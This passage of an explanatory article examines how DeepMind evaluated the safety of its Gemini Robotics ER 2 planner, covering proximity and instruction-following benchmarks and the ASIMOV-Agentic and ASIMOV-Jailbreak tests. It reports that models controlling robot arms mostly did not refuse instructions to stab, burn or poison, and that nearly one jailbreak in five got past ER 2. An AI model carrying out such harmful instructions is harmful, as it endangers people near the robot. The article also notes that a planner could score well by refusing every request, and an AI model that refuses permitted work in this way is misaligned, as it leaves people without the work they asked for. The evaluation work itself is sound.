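When the researchers shortened the conversation history in long sessions to the 20 latest messages and a summary, the models generally behaved better, but GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. So a change that improves a planner's general behaviour can make it less safe. These are small, older models, and the main results came from text commands and invented sensor readings. The researchers hadn't finished their physical trials on a G1, so the results don't cover a walking robot.

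### What DeepMind tested in July 2026

Google used two benchmarks to compare the safety of ER 2 with that of ER 1.6.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Instruction Following | Obey physical limits while reasoning about a task | 47.2% | 97.9% |
| Human Proximity | Detect people within one metre | 51.1% | 93.0% |

The first benchmark tests whether the planner still applies a rule when it has a task to complete. For example, a developer might set a weight limit and then ask the robot to move a box that exceeds it. ER 2's error rate was 2.1%, compared with 52.8% for ER 1.6, a large improvement even if the older model was a weak baseline.

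The second benchmark tests whether the planner detects people nearby. If the questions are yes-or-no and half the scenes have somebody within a metre, ER 1.6 did about as well as random guessing. Google's launch post doesn't give the number of scenes or the proportion with somebody that close.

IT Brief UK links DeepMind's description of ER 2 as its safest robotics model to ASIMOV-2.0, an earlier safety benchmark. That benchmark uses realistic AI-generated images and videos of situations turning from safe to unsafe, according to its project page, *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*. If the July scores come from this benchmark, they measure how well ER 2 understands pictures and rules. Neither score shows whether a walking robot would stop in time.

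Google also tested the planner, ER 2, on a real humanoid. ER 2 halted the robot when a person was nearby, and the robot resumed work once the area was clear. This is the most relevant of the July tests, but Google doesn't report the number of trials, the stopping distance or whether the robot was walking. If it was standing at a table, it only had to stop its arms, which is much easier than stopping in the middle of a step.

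The automatic restart could save a lot of time in a busy workplace, but it requires the planner to detect correctly both when a person arrives and when they have left. Somebody who crouches behind a box may disappear from the camera's view without leaving the area. In the Siemens cell, the robot stayed still after any stop until an operator confirmed that it could continue.

A one-metre threshold also leaves little time to stop, because a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers that distance in 0.63 seconds. If the planner receives one image a second, as in Google's developer guide, the person could reach the robot before the next image arrived. Even if the planner detected the person instantly, the robot would not stop in time if it took a full second, as the G1 sometimes did. A developer could start slowing the robot when people are further away, or use a faster sensor to trigger the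 stop and keep the planner for less urgent decisions.

Google DeepMind doesn't present its planner as a substitute for certified safety equipment. The ER 2 model card prohibits safety-critical uses, including those in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure somebody. In material from the 1.5 period, the company also warned that stopping for people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Parada calls a safe stop near people "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", but a planner that can trigger a stop doesn't by itself meet those standards.

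### What a 7% error rate could mean in a busy room

ER 2 was wrong 7% of the time on the proximity benchmark. Suppose that it misses nearby people at the same rate, and that people come within a metre of the robot 200 times a day. With one image per approach, it would miss about 14 approaches a day.

If each person stayed nearby for three images and the errors were independent, the planner would miss somebody in all three about once every 15 days. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a person half-hidden by a shelf in the first image is likely to be half-hidden in the next two. If every error were of this kind, the planner would still miss somebody in all three images 14 times a day.

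The errors could also be false alarms. If the planner checked one image a second and falsely detected a person in 7% of them, it would stop the robot about once every 14 seconds. The robot would get very little done, and its owner might be tempted to switch the check off. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of ER 2's errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

These figures are not accident rates, because a person the planner misses may be behind the robot as it walks away or may step aside, or another layer may stop the robot. For illustration, suppose the robot was moving towards the person in one of every 20 misses, and the person failed to step aside in one of every 50 of those cases. Then 14 misses a day would lead to contact about once every 71 days, and most contacts at low speed would be minor.

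An accident can also happen without a detection error, for example if the robot slips after it has correctly stopped. The benchmark's mix of scenes may not match real conditions. It could include more difficult cases than a robot normally encounters, or leave out the poor lighting and dirty lenses of a warehouse.

### ASIMOV-Agentic and the Safety Technical Report

A planner that recognises a hazard still has to do something about it. DeepMind introduced a further benchmark in July, ASIMOV-Agentic, to test how the ER model acts when it directs a VLA. Parada describes three abilities that it measures:

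- *Refusing unsafe tool calls.* If somebody asks the robot to put a full watering can on top of a running computer, the planner should not send that instruction to the VLA.
- *Judging whether a task is possible.* If a box is too heavy or a shelf is out of reach, the planner should realise this before the robot tries.
- *Asking a person when unsure.* If the instruction is to throw away "the old bottle" and there are two bottles, the planner should ask which one.

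The examples here are illustrations, not benchmark items. Parada mentions unsafe tool calls "from a VLA", but in DeepMind's system the planner calls the VLA, so Parada probably means calls to a VLA. SiliconANGLE says the benchmark tests whether robots can avoid collisions and other risks. That makes it sound like a test of movement, while Google's description is about the planner's decisions.

Judging whether a task is physically possible matters more once a robot has legs. A robot at a table will usually just fail to lift something too heavy, but a standing humanoid may tip over. The planner therefore needs to estimate how far the robot can lean with a given load. It may not be able to, because the ER model works from images and text, and balance depends on forces that a camera can't show.

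The three abilities also have to be scored together, because a planner could avoid unsafe calls by refusing every request, or avoid acting on wrong guesses by asking a person about every step, but it would not be useful. The benchmark therefore needs plenty of safe, clear and feasible tasks that the planner should carry out without asking.

DeepMind directs readers to its *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report* for details. The text of the launch posts describes the benchmark but doesn't give ER 2's scores, and the ER 2 model card also refers to the report for results. Outsiders can check the planner's decisions because ER 2 is open to developers and DeepMind has released the benchmark data, but they can't check the complete walking robot this way.

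### Malicious instructions and version 2.5

A robot may also receive instructions from somebody who wants it to cause harm. The risk is greater if the robot can walk, since it can fetch a dangerous object from another room, whereas somebody has to put the object within reach of an arm on a table.

Models don't reliably refuse hazardous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September test in which three models controlled pairs of real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials across five hazardous tasks, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided evenly among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials had two refusals. The 278 trials without an explicit refusal didn't necessarily end in harmful acts, because the arms may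 have failed to do what they were told. The test didn't include a Gemini model or a walking robot.

With version 2.5 in November, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open benchmark of unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also reports jailbreak-resistance scores of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for ER 2. DeepMind didn't identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark, so it may come from a different test.

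The planner is still ER 2, and Argon only helped with development, so the higher figure does not measure the resistance of a robot running version 2.5. If the 82% applies to requests like those a robot might receive, nearly one attack in five would get past the planner. The low-level controller might not stop these attacks, because a robot can carry out a harmful instruction slowly and gently.

Parada also presents version 2.5 as safer. Guidance inside or alongside the VLA could steer a hand around a person while the robot is moving, without waiting for the planner's next check. To measure the benefit, DeepMind would have to compare collisions and close approaches with the guidance on and off. It would also have to report the task success rate, because a robot can avoid obstacles by hardly moving.

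For a humanoid, the guidance would also have to cover the feet, because swerving a hand around somebody may pull the robot off balance. DeepMind's product page for version 2.5 calls the robot's leg movements safe but cites no safety tests. In a useful test, Apollo 2 would carry a load among people and receive stop commands at random points in its stride, while testers counted how often it fell or touched somebody.
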